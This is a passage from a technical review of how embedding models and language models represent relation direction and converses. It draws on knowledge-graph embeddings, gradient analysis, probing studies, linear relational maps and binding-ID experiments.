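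The ranking argument may explain this, since a random antisymmetric relation among 50 entities almost certainly contains loops. When the relation was also transitive, meaning that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C, it could not contain loops, and TransE generalised perfectly.

Another model in the experiment gave each entity two unrelated vectors, one for when it comes first and one for when it comes second. This allows asymmetry even with a diagonal matrix, but the model failed on both symmetric and antisymmetric relations. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues suggest that it failed because the vectors are unrelated, so what the model learns about Ann as an owner doesn't help it with Ann as something owned. ComplEx avoids this by using an entity's vector in one position and its conjugate in the other, so the two vectors differ but use the same parameters.

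A model can score well on standard tests without representing direction properly. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that DistMult has difficulty encoding the difference between a relation and its inverse. But on facts from Freebase, a large database of general knowledge, it placed the correct answer among its top ten for 57.7% of questions, compared with 51.9% for the unrestricted matrix and 53.9% for TransE. They attributed this partly to the small number of training examples for each relation, which favours a model with fewer numbers to learn. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) also found DistMult to be a strong baseline, but calls the model's assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic".

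How these tests score answers probably matters too. Suppose DistMult has learned that Maria is Tom's parent and Eve is Maria's parent, and is then tested on who Maria's child is. It will give Eve a high score, because it scores "Maria is Eve's parent" the same as "Eve is Maria's parent". Tom may still come second, which counts as a success if the right answer only has to be in the top ten. On WordNet, a database of relations between words, DistMult did slightly better than the unrestricted matrix on the top-ten measure (94.2% against 92.8%), but worse on a measure that gives a right answer in second place half the credit of one in first (0.83 against 0.89).

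A model that can represent a relation and its converse may still not connect the two. RESCAL, TransE, ComplEx and RotatE all have separate parameters for "owns" and "is owned by", and nothing in their design forces one set to be the transpose, opposite or conjugate of the other. So the training data has to include enough facts in both forms for the model to learn the connection.

### When an update carries over to the converse

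A language model stores all its facts in one set of weights, not in a separate matrix for each relation. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) works out what would guarantee that when training makes a small change to the weights that raises the probability of "Ann owns Rex", the same change also raises the probability of "Rex is owned by Ann".

The argument uses gradients. The gradient of a fact is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how quickly the fact's score rises as that weight increases. A small update changes the score by approximately the sum of each number in the gradient times the change in the corresponding weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for "Ann owns Rex" and (1, −3) for "Rex is owned by Ann". An update of (0.03, 0.01) raises the first score by 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 but changes the second by 0.03 − 0.03 = 0, so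 the model has learned the fact in only one form.

Every possible update affects both forms equally only if their scores have the same gradient. If the gradients differed, an update in the direction of the difference would change one score more than the other. Similarly, a fact and its negation must have opposite gradients, so that any update that makes "Ann owns Rex" more likely makes "Ann does not own Rex" less likely.

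Chang and colleagues require the gradients of logically unrelated facts to be linearly independent. This rules out a trivial solution in which many facts share a gradient and can't change separately. A model can then learn that Ann owns Rex without changing its predictions about Ben's car. "Rex owns Ann" counts as unrelated to "Ann owns Rex" because the paper's logic treats all relations alike and has no rule that ownership is asymmetric.

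They prove that gradients satisfying these conditions must be sums of products. In each product, one factor depends only on the pair of entities and the other only on the relation:

gradient(Ann owns Rex) = Σ u(Ann, Rex) ⊗ v(owns)

This is also a tensor product, but it describes how facts change during training rather than how a hidden state stores them. The separation comes from combining negation with the logician Alfred Tarski's idea that rules of logic should not depend on which individuals they apply to. Renaming Ann as Ben affects only the pair of entities, negation affects only the relation, and the two can be applied in either order. Chang and colleagues use this to split the gradients into one part for the entity pair and one for the relation. Reversing the sign of v(owns) then negates the claim for every pair of entities.

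The converse adds a rule about order. Each product must be one of two types. In a symmetric product, neither factor changes when the terms are swapped and the relation is replaced by its converse. In an antisymmetric product, both factors change sign, and the two changes cancel. Using the numbers from the ComplEx example, let the symmetric factor for Ann and Rex be 10 and the antisymmetric factor be 5, and let both factors for "owns" be 1. "Is owned by" then has the factors 1 and −1:

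- "Ann owns Rex" has the gradient (10 × 1, 5 × 1) = (10, 5).
- "Rex is owned by Ann" has the gradient (10 × 1, −5 × −1) = (10, 5).
- "Rex owns Ann" has the gradient (10 × 1, −5 × 1) = (10, −5).

An update of (0.01, 0.02) raises the scores of the first two claims by 0.2 and leaves the third unchanged, so the model learns the fact in both forms without learning its reverse.

If negation reverses the gradient, a sum with one product for each relation and its negation can reproduce any table of gradients, so the product formula is not very restrictive. The stricter requirements are that the signs match exactly and that the independence condition holds, which requires at least as many independent directions in the weights as there are unrelated facts.

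A model that fails the conditions could still transfer some updates to the converse. Chang and colleagues prove only that gradients can't guarantee this transfer for every update. Training might happen to use directions that do transfer, or larger changes might have effects that help. In one 4-billion-parameter model, gradients predicted the effect of updates well up to a step size of 0.01 but poorly at 0.1.

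Chang and colleagues compared gradients in real models for 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", using the same answer for both prompts in a pair. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The theory requires −1, but the averages were 0.85 and 0.86 for two Qwen3 models and 0.62 for an OLMo 3 model, so an update that made a statement more likely would typically make its negation more likely too. They suggest that the reversal curse may have a similar origin, but they did not measure whether facts and their converses have matching gradients.

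### Causal direction in connection strengths

Direction can also be stored in the connections between groups of neurons. *Causal Learning with Neural Assemblies* (Kopadi and Kalles, 2026) describes DIRECT, a design for simulated neural assemblies, which are groups of neurons that become linked by firing together. Each assembly stands for a variable, such as inflammation or cognitive decline. Connections between assemblies run both ways but are stronger one way, and this difference in strength encodes the direction.

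To store "A causes B", DIRECT repeatedly activates the neuron assemblies for A and B together. Each time, it multiplies the strength of connections between active neurons by 1 plus a learning rate, which it temporarily raises for connections from A to B. If the rates were 0.10 forward and 0.05 backward, ten repetitions would multiply the forward connections by about 2.6 and the backward ones by about 1.6. Subtracting the average backward strength from the average forward strength gives the direction. The connections are asymmetric, like a bilinear matrix that differs from its transpose, but the asymmetry comes from local changes between active neurons, without gradients.

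Kopadi and Kalles tested the design on a model of Alzheimer's disease with 10 variables and 12 causal links. They activated only the neurons for one variable in a pair and calculated which neurons this would activate for the other. From cause to effect, 74% to 100% of these neurons belonged to the correct assembly, compared with 4% to 15% from effect to cause. The 12 pairs with the largest differences between the two directions were the 12 correct links. However, they had supplied those links during training, so DIRECT only had to store the causal directions, not discover them from data.

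## What probes find about direction in hidden states

Researchers often begin with linear probes to test whether a trained language model encodes the direction of a relation. These probes can often detect that two things are related, but they are less reliable at identifying the direction. The results also depend on which hidden states researchers probe and how they build the test.

### How to build a fair probe study

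To probe for ownership, a researcher could write a few hundred sentences such as "Ann owns the dog", run each through a model and save the hidden state at the last token. She would then train a classifier on most of these states, with the correct answers as labels, and test it on the rest. High accuracy would not prove that the states encode ownership, because the classifier may rely on some other pattern that predicts the labels.

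A probe can take a shortcut by memorising words. If Ann is always the owner in the training sentences, a probe that recognises her name will also do well on new sentences about her. Researchers can prevent this by testing on words that never appeared in training. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that probed BERT, an early language model from Google, for category membership, such as a robin being a bird. Accuracy was above 90% when one word of each pair had appeared in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when neither had.

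A probe can also score well by exploiting an uneven mix of labels. If 90% of the word pairs in a dataset are unrelated, a probe that always answers "unrelated" is right 90% of the time. To measure this effect, researchers train a second probe on data that cannot contain the answer. Cao and colleagues replace every hidden state with random numbers and subtract the second probe's score from the first's. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues shuffle the hidden states so that they no longer match their labels.

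In one test, a probe had to predict which of 20 languages Llama 3.1 would name when asked what language a sentence was in. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98, compared with 0.05 for the shuffled version.

The choice of sentences matters too. In "the chef ate the soup", a probe can identify the agent from the words alone, because soup cannot eat. In "the nurse thanked the teacher", either person could have thanked the other, so the probe needs information about the grammar. Researchers can pair this sentence with "the teacher thanked the nurse" to form a minimal pair, in which both sentences have the same words but the roles are swapped.

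### Who did what to whom

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses reversible sentences of this kind to study four models trained only to predict words. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 Small (2019) have just over 100 million parameters each, while Llama 2 and Persimmon, both from 2023, have 7 and 8 billion. All four are small or old by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer models.

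Denning and colleagues wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four versions of each:

- "The attorney rescued the writer" keeps the roles and the grammar but uses near-synonyms.
- "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but is passive.
- "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but swaps the roles.
- "The attorney was rescued by the writer" changes the words, the grammar and the roles.

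They then measured the cosine similarity between each base sentence's hidden state and those of its four versions. For the three models that read from left to right, they used the state at the full stop. In all four models, the role-swapped sentence was closer to the base sentence than the passive version was. This held for an estimated 77% to 91% of sentence sets in Llama 2, and for 95% to 100% in BERT.

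People had the opposite tendency. When 117 participants rated the sentences for similarity, they judged the passive version closer to the original than the role-swapped one. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms, and the role-swapped sentence about as different from it as the version that changed everything.

However, cosine similarity mainly reflects the largest differences between vectors, so it can miss smaller ones. Suppose that a state has only two numbers. The first is 10 for an active sentence and −10 for a passive one, and the second is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is:

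- The base sentence is (10, 1) and the role-swapped sentence is (10, −1), so their similarity is (100 − 1) ÷ 101 = 0.98.
- The passive sentence is (−10, 1), so its similarity to the base sentence is (−100 + 1) ÷ 101 = −0.98.

The role-swapped sentence seems almost identical to the base sentence, yet the second number always identifies the agent.

Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether any part of the state carried the roles. They used 12 sentence structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Simple active and passive sentences alone would have allowed a shortcut, because two such sentences that mention the people in opposite orders have the same roles if only one contains "by". Each structure had two role assignments and 50 sets of words, which made 1,200 sentences.

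Researchers used a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' hidden states, whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Most accuracies were below 60%, and chance was 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held out. The code the classifier learned did not work across wordings, contrary to what the intrinsic view predicts.

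However, the classifier may have missed some of the information because of its task. If a state contained 1 when the man was the agent and −1 when the woman was, the difference between two states would be 0 for sentences with the same roles and either 2 or −2 for sentences with reversed roles. Unless the reversed pairs always came in the same order, no single cut-off could separate 0 from both 2 and −2. A probe that only had to identify the agent of one sentence would not have this problem.

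Attention gave a clearer result. Denning and colleagues tested all 144 attention heads in BERT, using the weights each head assigned between the main words of a sentence. They limited this test to BERT because the other three models cannot attend to later words. A classifier using the best head could tell whether two sentences had the same roles 79% of the time, and its accuracy barely changed with the number of grammatical differences between them. For comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. In this head, the verb and the gift both attended more to the agent than to the patient.

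An attention head calculates its weights from the hidden states of the words it compares, using a bilinear score much like a′Mb. The words' states must therefore jointly contain enough information to distinguish the agent from the patient in most of these sentences, even though the probes found little of it in the state for the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on this head.

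### Detecting a relation and detecting its direction

A probe might detect that "robin" and "bird" are related as member and category without identifying which is the category. Cao and colleagues tested separately whether probes could detect the relation and whether they could identify its direction. They took nouns from articles in which people had marked each word's meaning, and recorded each noun's hidden state in its original sentence. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word appeared in both training and testing. For each relation, the probe learned a matrix M and used it to compute a bilinear score for each pair.

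To test direction, they gave the probe each pair in both orders. If it labelled "robin" and "bird" correctly one way round, it also had to give the converse label the other way round. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three language models on most relations. The researchers have subtracted the scores of probes trained on random numbers, so 0 means no better than random:

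| Relation | Detecting the relation (F1 score) | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category (hypernym) | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Narrower category (hyponym) | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Whole (holonym) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Part (meronym) | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The probe detected part–whole pairs about as well as pairs of broader and narrower categories, but it was much worse at classifying part–whole pairs correctly in both orders. Before the subtraction, it was correct in both orders for 25% of category pairs and 7% of part–whole pairs. A pair counts as a failure if the probe reverses the relation, calls the pair unrelated or picks another relation, so the probe did not necessarily reverse the other 93% of part–whole pairs.

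Neither sentence links the robin to the bird, so the probe has to combine what each state contains about its own word. Even if it answers correctly in both orders, it may only be estimating how general each word is and treating the more general one as the category. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Limisiewicz and Mareček, who could predict a word's depth in a hierarchy of categories from about 20 dimensions of BERT's states. Depth ranks words from general to specific without recording which category each one belongs to.

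Another test suggests that the direction comes mostly from the words themselves. With the noun hidden from Llama and only the preceding text used, the score for getting broader categories right in both orders fell by an average of 0.17, from an original 0.18. Disrupting the context lowered it by only 0.02.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tests whether a probe's answer changes to the converse relation when two words are swapped. Both words appear in one prompt, such as "The word A relates to B", and the probe uses the average of the hidden states over all the prompt's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell after the swap from 88% to 81% for hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for hyponyms. Accuracy for pairs of unrelated words stayed at 91%.

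A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both word orders, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. For hyponyms in Llama they add up to 154%, so the states carry some information about order, although the best layer often differed between the two orders. In GPT-2, the hyponym accuracies were 74% and 45%. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent direction unevenly, favouring hypernyms.

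The two studies seem to disagree about antonyms. Diera and Scherp found them the easiest of the four relations they tested, with 98% accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1, while Cao and colleagues found them among the hardest, using the same size and version of Llama. The most important difference is probably where the words appeared. When "happy" and "sad" are in the same prompt, attention can carry information about the first word to the second, and the model can compute how they are related. When they are in separate sentences, neither word's hidden state can contain anything about the other word's sentence, so the probe itself has to identify the relation.

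The data also differed. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, with 137 pairs of antonym senses and 500,000 unrelated pairs. Diera and Scherp included verbs and adjectives, and used 1,000 antonym pairs and the same number of pairs for each other relation. Diera and Scherp's 98% is a raw accuracy, whereas the 0.15 in the table is an F1 score with the random score subtracted. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed to the difference in results is unknown.

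Antonymy is symmetric, so neither result is evidence about direction. But the comparison shows that a model may compute a relation when two words appear together, even if it is not detectable in their separate states.

### Linear maps from subject to object

In the studies above, probes received a pair and classified the relation. A linear relational embedding starts from one term and predicts the other:

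object state ≈ W × subject state + b

For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject state is the hidden state at "Davis" in one of the middle layers, and the object state is the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. For example, with a subject state of (2, 1), a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and a vector b of (1, 0), multiplying W by the subject state gives (3, 2), and adding b gives (4, 2). The model's last step turns (4, 2) into a word.

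Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed these embeddings in the early 2000s for small networks. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) showed that they also approximate what much larger models do. To find W, the researchers calculated how a small change to each number in the subject state would change each number in the object state. They averaged the results over eight examples, then multiplied the average by a constant because it underestimated the changes.

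"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" reports tests of 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, a linear map applied to the subject's hidden state gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

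The researchers also used the maps to edit facts. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they subtracted the object state for "trumpet" from the one for "guitar", applied an approximate inverse of W to the difference, and added the result to the model's hidden state for Miles Davis. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the linear map matched the model's answers.

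An inverse of W cannot provide the converse relation, from the trumpet back to Miles Davis, because many musicians play the trumpet and no map can lead from it to a single player. More importantly, the edits relied on the model going from the subject to the object, so they do not show that the model can start from "trumpet" and find a musician. A linear relational embedding has a direction because researchers choose which term to start from.

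Later work has tried to explain why the maps work for some relations and not others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Olmo 3 7B model, the linear map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. The researchers then put each subject into a neutral prompt, "X is known for", and estimated which words the subject's hidden state would lead the model to produce.

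The linear map tended to work better when the correct continuation ranked higher in this test. "Correct" here means the answer the model itself gave when asked about the relation. The correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. This suggests that the maps work best when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent before the model is asked for it.

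Rohweder and colleagues also split the formula into a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject. They tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and it gave 12 correct answers. It still gave 12 when they replaced its subject-dependent part with the one from the map for largest cities, but none when they used the constant part alone. In this case, the constant part determined which relation the map computed, and the subject-dependent part mainly supplied information about the country. However, they tested only two pairs of relations, and the corresponding replacement in the map for largest cities reduced the correct answers from 12 to 8.

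The maps also worked better for relations where training documents that mention the subject often mention the object too (a correlation of 0.45), and worse where documents that mention the object often mention the subject (−0.41). The negative correlation may partly reflect relations such as "father", where almost every subject has a different answer and the map's output could be any of hundreds of names.

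Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that would make answers available in this way. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts by giving each subject a vector that combines its answers for every relation. A small network then selects the answer for the relation in the question. France's vector, for example, could contain Paris as its capital and French as its language. When the researchers trained small transformers on artificial facts, the models developed this structure. The selecting network also worked on new facts without further training, once the researchers changed the subjects' vectors to match.

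In this design, the vector for France contains Paris, but the vector for Paris need not contain France. The relation from a capital to its country would be separate, with its answer stored in the vector for Paris. A model could therefore have a simple, linear record of a fact that it can use in only one direction.

A linear relational embedding can also miss linear structure. Valer and colleagues trained a probe to match the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, and found linear structure in several cases where the linear relational embedding found little. Their probe predicted the model's answers to questions about a sentence's tense and truth with F1 scores above 0.9 in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Tense and truth are properties of single sentences, so these results do not show whether the probe would do better on relations between two things.

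### Left and right as opposite vectors

TransE represents a relation and its converse as opposite steps, r and −r. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar pattern in how a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 represents space. "Left of" and "right of" are converses, as are "above" and "below", and "in front of" and "behind".

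The researchers wrote sentences about 61 objects, such as "The cup is above the table", and trained linear probes to identify the relation from the hidden state just before the full stop. The probes were almost always correct. Each probe had a weight vector for its relation. In layer 24, the vectors for "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, with a reported similarity of 0.96, apparently after reversing one of them. The similarity was only 0.45 for "above" and "below" and 0.11 for "in front of" and "behind".

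Only "left" and "right" were clearly opposite in the full hidden state. After the researchers projected the vectors into three dimensions, all three pairs had similarities above 0.97, but this is weaker evidence. The usual method for such projections, principal component analysis, first subtracts the average vector, which turns a single pair into exact opposites. For example, (5, 1) and (3, 1) point in similar directions, but subtracting their average, (4, 1), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The effect is weaker with six vectors, but it could still exaggerate how opposite they are.

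Hidden states for the first object in a sentence clustered by whether it was above, below, left or right of the second, and states for the second object formed roughly the mirror image. This is closer to evidence about roles than the opposite weight vectors are, since a probe can learn opposite weights just from the presence of the word "left" or "right".

Tehenan and colleagues then added the vectors to the hidden state at the final token and asked the model where the object was. It named the intended direction in 446 of 600 cases. The vectors for "above", "below" and "left" each succeeded in all 100 cases, "right" in 79, "in front" in 62 and "behind" in only 5. The vectors clearly affect the model's answers, but they may do so only by making a word such as "left" more likely, without changing the arrangement the model represents. A stricter test would also involve asking the model where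 the other object is, since that answer should change too if the arrangement has changed.

### What a successful probe does not show

A model can hold correct information in a hidden state and still give a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues showed this by stating a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", twice in a prompt before asking GPT-J to complete the sentence again. The model's top answer was correct for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the researchers applied the linear map for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject ("England"), the map's top answer was correct for 54% of them.

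Probes can also accurately predict a model's answers when those answers are wrong. Valer and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether sentences were subjective or objective, and it did slightly worse than if it had always chosen the more common label. But their probe predicted the model's answers with an F1 score of 0.88. A probe trained on a model's answers about who owns the dog could likewise do well by learning the model's mistakes.

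Changing the hidden state and measuring only the effect on the probe does not establish whether the model itself uses the information the probe finds. Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features from a large set. In Llama 3.1, they removed the 256 of 32,768 features that most influenced the probe for each relation. The probe then stopped giving the correct answer for 41% of hyponym pairs and 35% of hypernym pairs. Removing random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

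These features clearly matter to the probe, but Diera and Scherp selected them for that reason. They did not measure the effect on the words Llama produces, and they make no claim about it.

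## How models keep track of who owns what in a text

A language model that reads "Ann has the key, Bo has the map" has to track which person has which object. The pairings are new, so the model has to record them in its hidden states. Those states must contain more than the names and objects, because "Ann has the map, Bo has the key" has the same names and objects but pairs them differently.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with binding IDs, which are tags that the members of a pair share. With this text and the question "Who has the map?", the account works as follows:

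1. The model gives the first pair one tag and the second pair another. The tags don't depend on the words, so "Cal has the lamp" would get the same tag as "Ann has the key" if it came first.
2. The hidden state at "Ann" combines Ann with the first tag, and the state at "key" combines the key with the same tag. The states at "Bo" and "map" contain the second tag.
3. When the question mentions the map, the model looks for a person with the map's tag and finds Bo.

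Feng and Steinhardt tested this account on where people live rather than on what they own. Their main task used texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. Other tasks were about the foods people like and the colours of shapes.

### Exchanging the tags

If the hidden state at "France" contains only France and a tag, replacing it should change only the model's answer about where Alice lives. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in Meta's LLaMA 30B with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one input into the model's run on another. When they replaced the first country's state with one from a different text, the model linked the first person to the new country, and its answer about the second person stayed the same.

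They also swapped the tags without changing the words. Suppose that France is (5, 0), Thailand is (2, 0), Alice's tag is (0, 1) and Bob's tag is (0, 4). The state at "France" starts as (5, 1) and the state at "Thailand" as (2, 4). Adding the difference between the tags, (0, 3), to the state at "France" gives (5, 4), which contains Bob's tag. Subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" gives (2, 1), which contains Alice's.

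In the real model, the researchers estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular words mostly cancelled out. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
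| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

In the last row, a second edit restored the correct answers, as the matching account predicts. If the edits had simply damaged the states, the second one would have made the answers worse. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The edited states come before the question, so the model must record who goes with what before it reads the question. The intrinsic view predicts that the model also records the direction of the relation by then, but these experiments establish this only for the pairing.

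Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia, but not in every task. In one task, the model read a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" and then classified a film review by giving the letter. The state at the end of "Negative" contained the letter itself instead of a binding ID. When the researchers replaced that state with the one from a list with the letters swapped, the model's answers almost always changed, although the word was the same.

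### The order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information that attention uses, so that the second person's state appeared to come before the first person's. The model's answers hardly changed. Order may still matter, because the model had already computed the states and could have stored the order in them.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found that in the middle layers, the hidden states for the box labels lined up along one direction in list order, whatever the labels were.

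The researchers then moved the state for Box Z along this direction in steps. In one example, the model's answer changed from the coffee to the stone after one step and to the map after two. The answer was still the map after three steps, then became the fifth, sixth and seventh objects after four, five and six steps, skipping the fourth object. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

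The results were similar for texts such as "The bean is sold by person Alex", followed by the prompt "Person Alex is selling the". The text and the prompt state the relation from opposite sides, but the model can complete the prompt just by finding the product that shares Alex's tag. It doesn't need to know who is selling and what is being sold, so the result doesn't show that the model understands converses.

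Order works less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, order controlled the answer near the start and end, but in Gemma 2 2B it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Models also used two other mechanisms:

- The lexical mechanism searches for the word in the question. To answer "What does Bo have?", the model looks for an object whose state contains Bo.
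- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. To answer "Who has the map?", the model takes a pointer to Bo from the state at "map" and follows it back to Bo.

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers wrote pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicted a different answer. One text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the other, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. They then copied the model's state at the final token of the second input into the first. If that state contained Ann's place in the order, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first text. If it contained Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it contained a pointer to the pie, the answer should be "pie".

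Which mechanism mattered more depended on where the answer was in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula combining all three mechanisms to the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B gave to each answer. The table shows how closely its predictions matched, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer last in its group |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
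| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.75 |

This happens because the model reads from left to right, so the state at "map" can contain information about Bo, but the state at "Bo" can't contain information about the map. The model therefore answers "Who has the map?" and "What does Bo have?" in different ways, even though both concern the same pair. The difference depends on word order rather than on who the owner is, so if the text were "The map belongs to Bo", the mechanisms for the two questions should be swapped.

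### How training produces the tags

These experiments all used models that were already trained, so they don't show why the tags develop. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a binding task. Each input contained two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the answer is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 20,000 and paired them differently each time, so memorising pairs didn't help.

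A transformer the size of GPT-2 Small developed binding IDs. Li and Webb calculated two averages of the model's state at the query, one for queries containing a member of the first pair and one for queries containing a member of the second. Swapping them made the model give the other pair's answer 100% of the time, even for words not used to calculate the averages. The swap worked equally often in a simpler network with no attention.

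The tag was again a position in the order of the pairs. When the researchers reversed that order, two attention heads in the first layer carried the old position over to the new text, and the model tended towards the answer now in that position.

Li and Webb argue that tags emerge when training data are too varied for models to rely on shortcuts based on particular words. With a vocabulary of 5 words, swapping the averages changed the answer only 23% of the time. With the full vocabulary, the rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word could be only an entity (like "Alice") or only an attribute (like "tall").

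A related experiment shows why this might matter for ownership. Models had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB, and in some versions each word appeared only as A or only as B during training. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on ordinary tests but failed when the words switched roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed both tests.

Ordinary text resembles the restricted version in one respect, since it describes people owning dogs and not the reverse. Large language models still develop binding IDs, perhaps because their training text varies so much in other ways.

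### What identifies the owner

Sharing a tag is a symmetric relation, so it can't show whether Ann or the key is the owner. The tag is still enough to answer "Who has the key?" because the answer must be a person, and Ann is the only person in the pair.

That clue disappears when either party could own the other. Suppose a text says "Acme owns Birch, Cedar owns Dunn", and all four are companies. A model that only matched tags would answer as follows:

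| Question | Answer from matching tags | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which company owns Dunn? | Cedar | Cedar |
| Which company does Cedar own? | Dunn | Dunn |
| Which company owns Cedar? | Dunn | The text doesn't say |

Only the last of these questions exposes the problem, though a chain of ownership would too. In "Acme owns Birch, Birch owns Cedar", Birch belongs to both pairs, so matching tags would return both Acme and Cedar as Birch's owner.

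Most binding experiments avoid this difficulty because each word's type identifies its role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the words for each role from a separate set. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later method that uses one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a "binding probe" to detect which belong together. If the binding probe pairs Greg with Italy, the result is LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Greg comes first because "Greg" is a name, not because the probe has detected that he is the resident.

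The question can also determine which member of a linked group the model returns. Feng and Steinhardt wrote texts that linked three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and asked for the name, the country or the hobby. The model was right at least 99% of the time for each question, and exchanging the tags reduced its accuracy to 3% or less. One group of tagged words could supply three different answers, but each answer was a different type of word.

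The remaining source is grammar, which a model needs for the company example. Feng and Steinhardt allow each tag to have two vectors, one for the person and one for the country, so a model could in principle use them to mark which side of a relation each word is on. But in their main task the person always came first, so the vectors could reflect the type of word, its place in the sentence or its role.

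Another of their tasks reversed the order by naming the shape before its colour. With colours treated like people and shapes like countries, tag differences from this task still gave 71% accuracy on residence questions about three people, compared with 88% for the residence task's own tags and 33% for chance. This is weak evidence that the tags don't depend much on which member of a pair comes first.

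Li and Webb's unrestricted task is unusual because any word could be an entity or an attribute, so the network couldn't use a word's type to tell which it was. But each attribute came immediately after its entity, and the query always named an entity. The network only had to find that entity in the input and return the next word. It never had to retrieve an entity from its attribute.

A more detailed code could record the relation as well as the pair. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied longer texts, such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the state at "Berlin" contained one number for Jose, the second person, and another for "lives in", the second relation. These numbers formed a grid with a cell for each combination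 of person and relation. Changing the relation number made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring cell.

A grid like this could represent direction. If Birch owns Cedar and is owned by Acme, Cedar and Acme could occupy different cells in Birch's row. But Birch would also have to be an attribute of Acme, and the 2026 study does not establish how a model assigns numbers when a word switches from having attributes to being one. Experiments that edit agent and patient inside a model test grammar's contribution more directly.

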